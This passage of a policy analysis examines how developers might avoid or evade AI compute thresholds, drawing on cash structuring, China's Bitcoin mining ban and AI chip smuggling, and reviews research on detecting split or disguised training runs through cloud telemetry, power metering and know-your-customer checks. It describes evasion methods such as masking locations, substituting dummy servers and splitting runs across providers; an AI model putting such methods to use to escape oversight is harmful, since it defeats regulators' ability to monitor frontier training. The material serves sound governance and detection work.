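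Frontier AI thresholds have the same weakness that French unions faced. The number that decides whether the law applies is in the developer's own records, there is more than one way to calculate it, and under the American state laws nobody routinely checks it. A developer trying to avoid a threshold might find it easier to change the reported number than the training run.

### Cash deposits and the fear of attention

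Works councils are expensive, so employers had a reason to avoid them, and some tried. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, but this rule puts a much smaller burden on the customer, because the bank fills in the form and a report does not mean that the customer has done anything wrong. The Treasury set the threshold in 1972 and had not adjusted it for inflation when GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) reviewed it for Congress.

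People still split their deposits to stay below the reporting threshold, which US law calls structuring. *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring*, from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, gives the example of someone who deposits $9,900 on several different days. Structuring is illegal even if the money was obtained legally, and much of it apparently was. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, sampled the federal tax service's structuring cases, in which the government mostly seized money through civil forfeiture. The audit found that the owner had obtained the money legally in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations where its origin could be established.

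The tax service chose which cases to pursue, so this is not an estimate for everyone who splits deposits. It does show that people with nothing criminal to hide will sometimes avoid a report. Some may have wanted privacy or feared an investigation, and AI developers could have similar motives. A transparency report may cost little to write, but it can attract questions from regulators, journalists and people who want to sue. These burdens also belong in K, and could give developers more reason to avoid a disclosure duty than the $2 million in the example suggests.

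In *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice*, Nershi (2024) examined transactions at more than 60 cryptocurrency exchanges, which had to check customers' identities and backgrounds once a transaction reached 1,000 dollars or euros. She found suspicious patterns consistent with customers sizing their transactions to avoid the checks. Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing could face the same problem if they applied only above a certain order size.

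### Is there bunching among AI models?

If AI developers are avoiding thresholds, there should be unusually many models trained with just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP and unusually few just above. Epoch AI's public database of training-compute estimates cannot confirm or rule out such avoidance, because it has too few models and its estimates are too rough.

Suppose there were 40 models in each tenfold range of training compute, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and that outsiders knew every total exactly. About four models would fall between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and another four between 10²⁵ and 1.25 × 10²⁵. If two of the upper four developers shrank their runs to avoid the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, six models would fall below it and two above. Half of the developers close enough to respond would have done so, yet chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in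 seven. The pattern would stand out only if nearly all four shrank their runs. Garicano and colleagues had a much larger sample, of about 200,000 firms.

Error in the estimates is an even bigger obstacle. When Garicano and colleagues simulated noisier data, the bulge at 49 employees was still visible with a typical error of about 16%, but almost impossible to see with one of about 65%. Vladimir Nesov's two guesses for Anthropic's Opus 4 models differ by a factor of at least three. One revision does not establish the typical error, but errors of that size would spread any bulge over a range far wider than the bulge itself. The EU's count also includes synthetic data, which Epoch AI's estimates leave out.

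For some models, the compute total is reliable because the developer published the number of parameters and tokens. Even so, a total just below a threshold may not mean that the developer was avoiding it. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 alongside the 405-billion one. If the smaller model was trained on the same 15.6 trillion tokens as the larger one, it took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or two-thirds of the EU's threshold. Meta was clearly not trying to stay out of the systemic-risk class, since the larger model is well above the threshold.

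A better test would compare models from before and after a rule, as Kleven and Waseem did with the 2008 tax reform. The United States introduced and later revoked Executive Order 14110, which might have allowed such a comparison. But *Certified Safe* reported in 2024 that no model had yet passed the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the comparison would show little about avoidance. Developers have now reached 10²⁶, and California's law took effect in January 2026, so a useful comparison may become possible once the compute totals of more models are known.

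### Comparing public lists with known models

Evasion would leave a different trace, a model above a threshold but missing from the official list. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, there does not seem to be a public version that outsiders could check against Epoch AI's estimates. They cannot use New York's register yet either, because the law is not in force.

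These comparisons will have limits even when the lists exist. New York will register companies rather than models, so its list could reveal only that a large developer had failed to register. A model might be missing from the EU list because it isn't on the European market or because the Commission accepted that it poses no systemic risk. The outside estimate might also be wrong, as Nesov's first figure for the Opus 4 models may have been.

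No developer has been publicly confirmed to have shrunk a training run to stay under a compute threshold, or to have unlawfully hidden a run that was above one. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, because both would be hard to see from outside. A somewhat better reason to think they are rare so far is that the duties now in force mostly require disclosure and risk management, which cost a large developer little compared with the value of a better model. A rule that stopped training runs would give developers a much stronger reason to shrink or hide them.

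### Other reasons for a low or secret total

Many models have low or unpublished compute totals for reasons unrelated to the law, such as efficiency. According to Sam McCandlish, some of Anthropic's Claude models took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company trying only to stay under the threshold would have had no reason to go so far below it. If Anthropic also had at least one model above the threshold, as his wording suggests, keeping the others small would have spared it little more than a separate report for each.

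Commercial secrecy explains why so many compute totals are missing. A competitor that knows a model's size and training data can learn a good deal about how it works and what it costs to run. Developers have this reason for secrecy whether a model is far below a threshold or far above it, and would have it even without thresholds, so an unpublished total is poor evidence of evasion. Secrecy does make evasion easier, though, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer is evading a threshold or protecting its methods.

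The third explanation is a shortage of chips. One Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, according to Heim and Koessler. A training run might achieve 40% of that speed. A company with 5,000 of these chips would then reach about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, roughly half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. To reach the threshold in the same time, it would need more than 10,000 chips. Companies with similar supplies of chips would reach similar totals, so even a real cluster of models below the threshold could result from how many chips developers were able to buy, whether or not they considered the AI Act.

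Avoidance differs from all of these because the company changes its plan. Its own records would show both the original and reduced totals, while an outsider would have at most a rough estimate of the reduced total.

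## What happened where computing was banned, restricted or made subject to registration?

No government is known to have banned AI training above a compute threshold, so there is no direct evidence of how developers would respond to a ban. But governments have restricted other kinds of computing. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, and the United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Since 2023, China has also required companies to file many public AI services with a regulator. People broke each of these rules, and outsiders have had mixed success in measuring how many did.

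### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to add the next block of transactions to a public ledger, and the winner earns new bitcoins. The computers make guesses, called hashes, until one guess is right. Miners measure computing power in guesses per second, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is 10¹⁸ guesses per second.

China used to dominate cryptocurrency mining. Its share of the world's mining was more than 65% in April 2020 and 46% a year later, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. In 2021 the authorities carried out a series of crackdowns and then imposed a blanket ban in September, according to Forkast, another news site.

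*Bitcoin mining* (2022), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, gives the best-known figures on the aftermath. The totals below, and China's computing power in January, are calculated from the shares the centre published.

| | August 2021 | September 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share | 0% | 22.3% | 21.1% |
| China | 0 EH/s | 30.5 EH/s | 39.6 EH/s |
| Rest of the world | 120.7 EH/s | 106.2 EH/s | 148.0 EH/s |
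| Total | 120.7 EH/s | 136.7 EH/s | 187.6 EH/s |

Taken literally, the table means that every miner in China switched off and that the country had more than a fifth of the world's mining again a month later. The centre considers this unlikely because finding or building hidden sites on that scale takes time. It thinks many miners never stopped and only disguised their locations.

The centre's method allows miners to disguise their location in this way. Most miners join a pool, which combines its members' computing power and shares out the rewards. Four pools gave the centre summaries of where their members were connecting from, and the centre used these to estimate each country's share of the whole network. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a virtual private network (VPN) in Germany is therefore counted as being in Germany. The data put 3% of the world's mining in Germany and 2% in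 Ireland, although the centre knows of no significant mining in either country.

The rest of the table supports this explanation. Recorded computing power outside China fell by about 14 EH/s in the month when China's reappeared. Some of the Chinese capacity that seemed new had probably been counted in August under other countries' names.

The centre believes that VPNs normally distort its figures only moderately, because a distant connection slows miners down and costs them money. The ban briefly made hiding their location worth that loss. Later, miners seem to have become confident enough to use connections inside China, so the January share of 21% is more believable than the zero in July and August. The January figure could still be too low, if some miners kept using VPNs to appear to be abroad, or too high, since three of the four pools had Chinese origins and may have had unusually many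 Chinese members.

VPNs cannot hide the network's total computing power, which anyone can estimate from how quickly new blocks appear. It fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, less than a third of its level before the ban, so the crackdown did shut down a great deal of mining. By late December the total had almost recovered, largely because miners had moved abroad. Moving to a place such as Texas was avoidance rather than evasion, which meant continuing to mine in secret in China. Recorded mining in the United States grew from 26 EH/s in June to 71 EH/s in January, and in October *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that the country had taken the lead.

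Officials looked for the remaining miners partly through electricity use. In Sichuan, for example, the authorities told power companies to search for customers who were mining and cut off their power. Miners operating in secret responded by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over many small sites.

A regulator that banned large training runs should therefore distrust an immediate fall in reported activity. It would also have worse data than the Cambridge researchers did, because AI training produces no public ledger for estimating the world total and developers have no reason to connect to anything like a mining pool.

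However, Bitcoin mining is easier to scatter than AI training. Each mining machine can work almost alone, whereas the chips that train a large model normally sit close together and exchange data constantly. The fifth of world mining that stayed in or returned to China therefore does not indicate how much AI training would survive a ban.

### Smuggled AI chips

Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US licence to send China AI chips above certain performance limits, and the United States tightened those limits a year later. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, openly avoided the tighter limits by designing a chip called the H20 that complied with them. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted that chip too, in April 2025.

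The rules have changed several times since. The US government lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, allowed case-by-case licensing of some chips more powerful than the H20 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Nvidia has since stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it could ship there under licence.

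Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers also brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the AI computing capacity in China and three times what the country had bought in H20 chips.

Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same trade from both ends:

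- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Indictments and news reports describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI made allowances for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled the number up to include smuggling that nobody had detected. This gave a median of about 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of about 700,000.

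The combined figure is a weighted average of random draws from both estimates. Averaging narrows the range, which is reasonable only if the two estimates are wrong for different reasons.

The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, with a range of 10 to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A share of 10% implies eight times as much smuggling as a share of 80%. Two cases, involving servers from Super Micro and chips bought by the Singaporean company Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of the publicly alleged total. Megaspeed is included because it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies diverting any to China.

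Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), estimated 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on that work to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS method for its count of sellers. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three are probably wrong in the same direction.

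Customs data offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all servers like those in the Super Micro case, it would amount to roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents on this one route. Not every server contains AI chips, and the two countries may record goods in transit differently, so the gap suggests smuggling but does not show how much.

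Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is more than enough chips for a training run that reaches the legal thresholds. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, about 32,000 of them, or 5% of the central estimate, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. But the smuggled chips went to many buyers. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, far too few for a run of that size.

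### Two prosecutions

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion in AI technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, according to The Indian Express article *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The company is not a defendant.

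In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to check servers that were supposedly in storage but, according to the indictment, had already gone to China. Sun allegedly helped the group set up dummy servers in their place and lied to the officer. An inspector who counts machines without switching them on can miss such a substitution.

Epoch AI notes that the indictment traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, though it suggests that prosecutors believe at least half of the chips in the $2.5 billion scheme arrived there. The uncertainty about the amount, even in the best-documented case, helps explain why the overall estimates have such wide ranges.

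The Hao Global case was much smaller and ended in a plea deal, which indicates that 1,776 H100 chips reached China. These chips could perform about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if they ran together for 90 days at 40% of their top speed, which is just over half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer could use them to train a substantial model and stay below every threshold for the most heavily regulated models.

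Routine records and border checks have caught less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reported that customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized a single shipment worth about as much. Its 72 servers had been declared as computer parts.

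CNAS (2025) found that the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while its responsibilities grew. It gave this as one reason smuggling is widespread and hard to measure.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips in other countries, so they could use the chips without smuggling them. A Malaysian firm, for example, could own the chips and sell a Chinese customer time on them. Exporters did need a licence to supply a Chinese company's own foreign subsidiaries, as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) explained.

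Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in data centres there and take the models home. The plan did not require bringing any chips into China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented capacity, so it understates the foreign computing power available to Chinese developers.

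On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), suppliers now need a licence for a data centre anywhere in the world that serves companies headquartered in China, above a limit of 12 million units of "aggregate TPP". TPP is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. Running for 90 days at 40% of top speed, they could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

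The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. After that, renting above the limit without a licence will be evasion, even if the same contract was previously lawful avoidance.

Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the rule treats as especially likely transit points. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are also exempt. A customer could therefore describe training a language model as work on a recommendation system, and the data centre might find this hard to check.

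Chinese companies had expected tighter rules. Head Topics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity* reports that earlier in November a major Chinese cloud provider discussed reserving Nvidia chips abroad, smaller AI laboratories considered doing the same, and traders in China began to stockpile smuggled processors. These accounts come from a few unnamed people and don't include how much capacity anyone reserved. They suggest that a planned restriction can increase the activity it is meant to reduce, at least until it takes effect. Advance notice of a limit on training runs could likewise lead developers to start large runs early.

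The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access itself. Nvidia has also imposed its own limits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that, to remain official Nvidia partners, companies must now provide 51% of their services to non-Chinese clients and join its tracking system, Fleet Intelligence.

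### Rules on where chips are

Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced AI chips. As drafted, the bill would allow verification by site inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

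The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports and chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that by early December the congressional leaders and committee chairs whose approval was needed had agreed to keep all three in the final text. None of the three measures had become law yet.

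The act targets smuggling and would do little about rentals, because a chip in a Malaysian data centre would correctly report its location as Malaysia, whoever was using it.

### China's filing duty for AI services

The mining ban and the export controls were meant to stop an activity, whereas China's rules for generative AI allow one under certain conditions. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice this includes most public chatbots. An app that only connects to a model already on file can register through a simpler process.

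China's filing rules have no compute threshold, so a small company with a modest model may have to file. A company that trains a very large model but uses it only in-house does not, because the rules exclude companies that don't offer a service to the public. American state laws have different gaps, and California's, for example, does not cover popular services based on smaller models.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, said 346 generative AI services had completed the required filing by the end of March 2025. The number has grown since. In April 2025 the regulator began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, including by services that had skipped the required filing or registration. In June it announced that the first stage had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, AI agents and "mini-programs" (small apps that run inside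 larger ones such as WeChat).

The figure of 3,500 products shows that violations were common, but it is not enough to calculate a rate of evasion. Some of the products broke other rules, such as those on fake nude images, and many small apps can rely on a single model, so the figure does not mean there were ten unfiled services for every filed one. The regulator was also reporting on its own campaign and did not estimate how many products it had missed.

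Unfiled services are fairly easy to find one at a time. A service offered to the public has to attract users, so it appears in app stores, on platforms or in search results, where officials can also look for it. Apps must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so app stores and the public can notice when the number is missing. Users and competitors can also complain.

The unofficial resale of foreign models is harder to track. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, but resellers open accounts elsewhere and sell the access on. The developer sees the reseller's account but not the reseller's customers, who may not know which model they are using. The developer's records can therefore show heavy use of a model but list the wrong country and users. A reseller that advertises openly can be found in the same way as any other unfiled service, but one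 that supplies a few companies privately leaves much less evidence.

### Incentives and visibility

The prices of smuggled chips roughly indicate what companies will pay to get around a ban. Epoch AI's list of cases puts resale prices at one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price and implies a normal price of about $25,000 for an H100. At those prices, the 1,776 chips in the Hao Global case would have cost an extra $22 million to $44 million. Part of that premium covers the smugglers' risk and part reflects scarcity, but buyers evidently considered the chips worth it. If California banned runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and kept its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, the fine would be small by comparison.

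Filing a chatbot in China takes time and brings official scrutiny, but the provider can then sell it openly. This weakens the incentive to evade, at least for companies whose products the authorities would accept. Some providers still fail to file, perhaps because they do not know the rules, expect a refusal or think nobody will notice a small app. Current rules for AI developers in Europe and the United States are closer to this filing duty than to a ban.

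Evasion is easier to see when people need outsiders to make money. Miners connected to pools to collect their rewards, and chip smugglers advertised to find buyers, which is how reporters could count them. A chatbot operating without the required filing also needs users. A developer that trains a model for its own use doesn't need customers. It still needs chips, electricity and staff, but it can get them without advertising to the public.

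Moving abroad was a common response to rules that depended on location. Miners left for the United States and Kazakhstan, and Chinese developers rented computers in Malaysia. The EU's AI Act gives developers less reason to move their training, because a provider's duties depend mainly on whether it places the model on the European market. A company that trains in Malaysia and sells in France still has to comply, but the duties generally don't apply to a model it never sells in Europe. A ban on training in one country would be easier to escape by moving.

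The miners who remained in China survived partly by using small, scattered sites. AI developers cannot easily do the same while a powerful model needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, but better algorithms are reducing that number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines proposed international agreements to control AI hardware. It concludes that as dangerous models need less compute, finding hidden computing sites will become unworkable before tracking new chips or monitoring known sites does.

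## Can a training run be split to stay under a threshold, and would anyone notice?

Compute structuring, the AI counterpart of splitting cash deposits, means splitting or disguising a computing job so that no part of it triggers a reporting duty. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three forms. A developer can run the pieces in sequence, with each job resuming training where the last one stopped, or in parallel, as separate jobs that train one model together. It can also disguise a training job as something else, such as a weather simulation.

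Splitting a training run between sites does not lower its total compute under laws such as California's, so failing to report a frontier model trained this way would still be evasion. But splitting can hide the total from outsiders who see only part of the run, especially the cloud companies that rent out the chips.

### Training one model at several sites

Developers usually train a large model by running copies of it on many groups of chips. Each group works through a different share of the training text, and the groups normally combine their results into one update after every step. This requires very fast connections, which is a major reason for putting all the chips in one place. With newer methods, the copies train separately for longer before combining results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that these methods often cut the need for synchronization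 by a factor of up to 500.

Companies have lawful reasons to train at several sites. The largest runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts of power, enough for about 80,000 households, and few places can supply that much. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini 1.5. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, because one company coordinates the work. They use "decentralised training" for projects in which many contributors pool their chips with no central coordinator. By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips in different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections, although these models did worse on tests than others of similar size.

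*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates distributed training used to escape regulation. It finds that this looks affordable at 10²⁴ FLOP but would cost billions of dollars at 10²⁶. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments and predicts large efficiency losses at scale. The largest published run of the kind it models used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of 10²⁶.

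A developer is unlikely to spend billions of dollars to avoid writing a safety plan. But in 2025 Scher and colleagues proposed an international ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would give developers a stronger motive to split a run and make splitting less expensive.

### Five assumptions about cloud companies

Seferis and Fist argue that authorities could probably detect compute structuring with the help of cloud companies. Their method rests on five assumptions:

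1. Fewer than ten cloud companies are able to run frontier training.
2. These companies can measure what each job does without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They can verify who their customers are.
4. They can share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
5. A developer wants to finish its model within a reasonable time.

The second assumption is the closest to being met. Customers have to say how many chips they want and for how long, and cloud companies already monitor power use and network traffic to keep their equipment running. Some also record how busy each chip is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the use of such records as feasible today. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and none cover chips that a developer owns and runs itself.

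The fourth assumption is much further from reality. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such reporting is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. They think cloud companies might start exchanging information voluntarily before those governments reach an agreement.

The first assumption is weaker for split runs than for whole ones. A cloud company too small to host an entire frontier run might still host a piece of one, so more than ten companies might have to share records. Seferis and Fist expect each piece of a frontier run to be very large as well, which would limit the number of possible hosts. This limit becomes less certain as better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

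Fifth, Seferis and Fist assume that a developer will accept a training time of at most about 18 months, although about 100 days is typical. If training in secret would take three years or more to avoid detection, they consider the result "effectively safe" even though such training is still possible, because other developers will have moved well ahead by then and regulators will have had time to react.

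This standard can be expressed as a number of chips. At 40% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs:

- about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days
- about 5,300 chips to finish in 18 months
- about 2,600 chips to finish in three years.

A regulator that noticed every customer using more than 2,600 of these chips for training would therefore meet the standard, however the customer divided the work. The limit would have to fall as algorithms improve. Seferis and Fist cite an improvement of about threefold a year. After one year at that rate, a developer with 2,600 chips could train an equally capable model in one year instead of three.

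### Telling training from other work

The method first sorts jobs by type, a step called workload classification. The cloud company measures each job's total number of operations, its operations per second, and the speed at which the servers exchange data, then compares each measurement with a limit.

| Measurements above their limits | Label |
|---|---|
| All three | Training |
| One or two | Potentially training |
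| None | Non-training |

If the customer declares that a job is training, the company accepts that without testing it. Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ total operations when the legal threshold is 10²⁶, because each piece of a split run uses fewer operations than the whole. A job below 10²⁴ can still get the middle label if it runs fast enough or its servers exchange data fast enough.

Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can disguise a training run only by adding activity, such as extra calculations or meaningless traffic, because the run still has to do all the arithmetic that training requires. This is convincing for the number of operations and their speed, but less so for data exchange, which the newer training methods were designed to reduce. A large job that exchanges little data would still exceed the limits on operations and speed, though, and count as potential training.

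However, a popular chatbot also performs an enormous number of operations, so it would get the same label as a disguised training run, and the three measurements alone might not tell the two apart. Seferis and Fist accept these false positives because they would rather inspect some innocent customers than miss a dangerous run.

They did not test the method on real cloud data. They consider the available datasets unrepresentative of frontier training, and support their claims by reasoning through scenarios. Other researchers have since tested the classification step, but not on cloud customers' records either.

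Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. A program trained on these readings identified with 98.2% accuracy whether a job was training. It wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training work as training.

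They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the program to recognize them. New disguises often worked at first, but the program caught all of them once it was trained on examples. It did worst against unfamiliar disguises designed using knowledge of how an earlier version worked, recognizing between 43% and 87% of those. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that used several chips at once. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, but the tests used no more than eight.

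Energy use is hard to disguise because training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as producing an answer. A developer can spread the extra energy use over a longer time, but that slows the training.

These results depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud customer would find the readings hard to falsify because the cloud company controls the machines. A developer with its own data centre could falsify them unless the chips had tamper-resistant hardware, which would have to be developed and installed first.

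A power meter outside the chip avoids some of this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electricity going into a single Nvidia H200 in five-second recordings. They could distinguish training from answering questions and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models new to their program. But a regulator is unlikely to get a meter onto every chip.

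Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether a meter for a whole building could detect training. During training, the chips calculate together and then exchange their results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. In simulations, a program that looked for this rhythm caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective disguise they tried, it still caught at least 87% of runs within a day. In small training experiments, that disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93 to 267%.

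The power data were entirely simulated, and other workloads with a similar power pattern also caused false alarms. Even a perfect meter would detect only that training was taking place. Most training is legal and well below the thresholds, so the authorities would still have to find out whether several jobs belonged to one larger run.

### Connecting the pieces

The second part of Seferis and Fist's method looks at all the jobs of one customer. It takes those labelled as training or potentially training and goes through every period between the start of the first job and the end of the last. Within each period it makes three additions:

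- It adds up jobs that ran one after another.
- It adds up jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
- It adds up combinations of the two, in case a developer used both forms of splitting.

If any total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed exceeds the limit, the customer is marked for inspection.

Suppose a customer runs three training jobs of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a row, each at a different cloud company. No company sees a job above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. A regulator that received all three records under one name would notice the total immediately, but it would have to ask whether the jobs had trained one model or three.

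Jobs that run in parallel are harder to connect, and the method looks for the data they exchange. If the groups of chips combined their results after every step, they might send each other 20 petabytes over a run. A training method that communicates 500 times less would reduce this to 40 terabytes. Seferis and Fist think that even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave enough traffic to notice, and that the traffic would come at regular intervals. They add that a training job normally doesn't need to exchange data with the outside world, so one that does deserves attention.

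Kryś and colleagues are less confident, because they think developers could probably hide the regular pattern and that parallel jobs would be difficult to detect without information from several cloud companies. Forty terabytes is also an ordinary amount for a business that stores video or backs up its files in the cloud. The traffic would stand out mainly if the regulator already suspected the job was training.

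Seferis and Fist say their detection method fails when parallel jobs exchange almost no data. A developer might, for example, be able to train parts of a model independently and combine them at the end. Detection would be even harder if each part needed only a small job. They say nobody had shown that this kind of training works at frontier scale, and that if it did, authorities might need verification built into the chips.

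A regulator could partly correct this failure by adding up all of a customer's training compute, whether or not the jobs exchanged data. That would catch the independent parts, but it would also flag every company that trained several unrelated models. It would work only if the regulator knew that the jobs belonged to the same customer.

### Know-your-customer rules

A company that rents chips through five subsidiaries can look like five customers. Know-your-customer rules, which come from banking and help to detect money laundering there, are meant to prevent this. They would require cloud providers to verify who is renting their chips. According to Ansari, the checks would cover a customer's real owners, its key staff and the purpose of the work.

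*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require cloud companies to verify every customer who uses more than a set amount of compute, and to turn away those they could not verify. The companies would log these customers' activity and report anything suspicious, and regulators would inspect the records.

Once the customers are known, adding up their compute is simple. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits based on billing and usage records, with this formula for each customer:

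compute = top speed of one chip × share of that speed used × seconds of use × number of chips

A customer running 1,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% of top speed would use about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it had the same contract with five cloud companies, the total would be just over 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. No company could calculate that total alone, so the paper concludes that cloud companies would probably need a platform for sharing the information.

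A know-your-customer threshold can encourage people to split training runs. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an autumn 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, warned that such a rule would give people who wanted to avoid identification "precise instructions" for doing so, since they could stay below the limit at each facility. This is a serious problem for a rule that counts compute at each facility separately. A limit on a customer's total across all facilities would be much harder to avoid, but someone would first have to verify the many cloud customers who rent only small amounts.

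The United States has considered general rules of this kind several times. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required data centres to check customers who rented enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The Commerce Department also proposed checks on foreign customers under the older Executive Order 13984, but does not seem to have finalised the proposal. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues judged that work on know-your-customer schemes was moving too slowly to deal with the risk of split runs.

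The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies introduced a narrower duty for chip suppliers, who must now ask whether a foreign data centre has customers from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A refusal to answer counts as a warning sign (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Whether the rule applies also depends on the customer's ultimate parent company, so a Chinese company cannot escape it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

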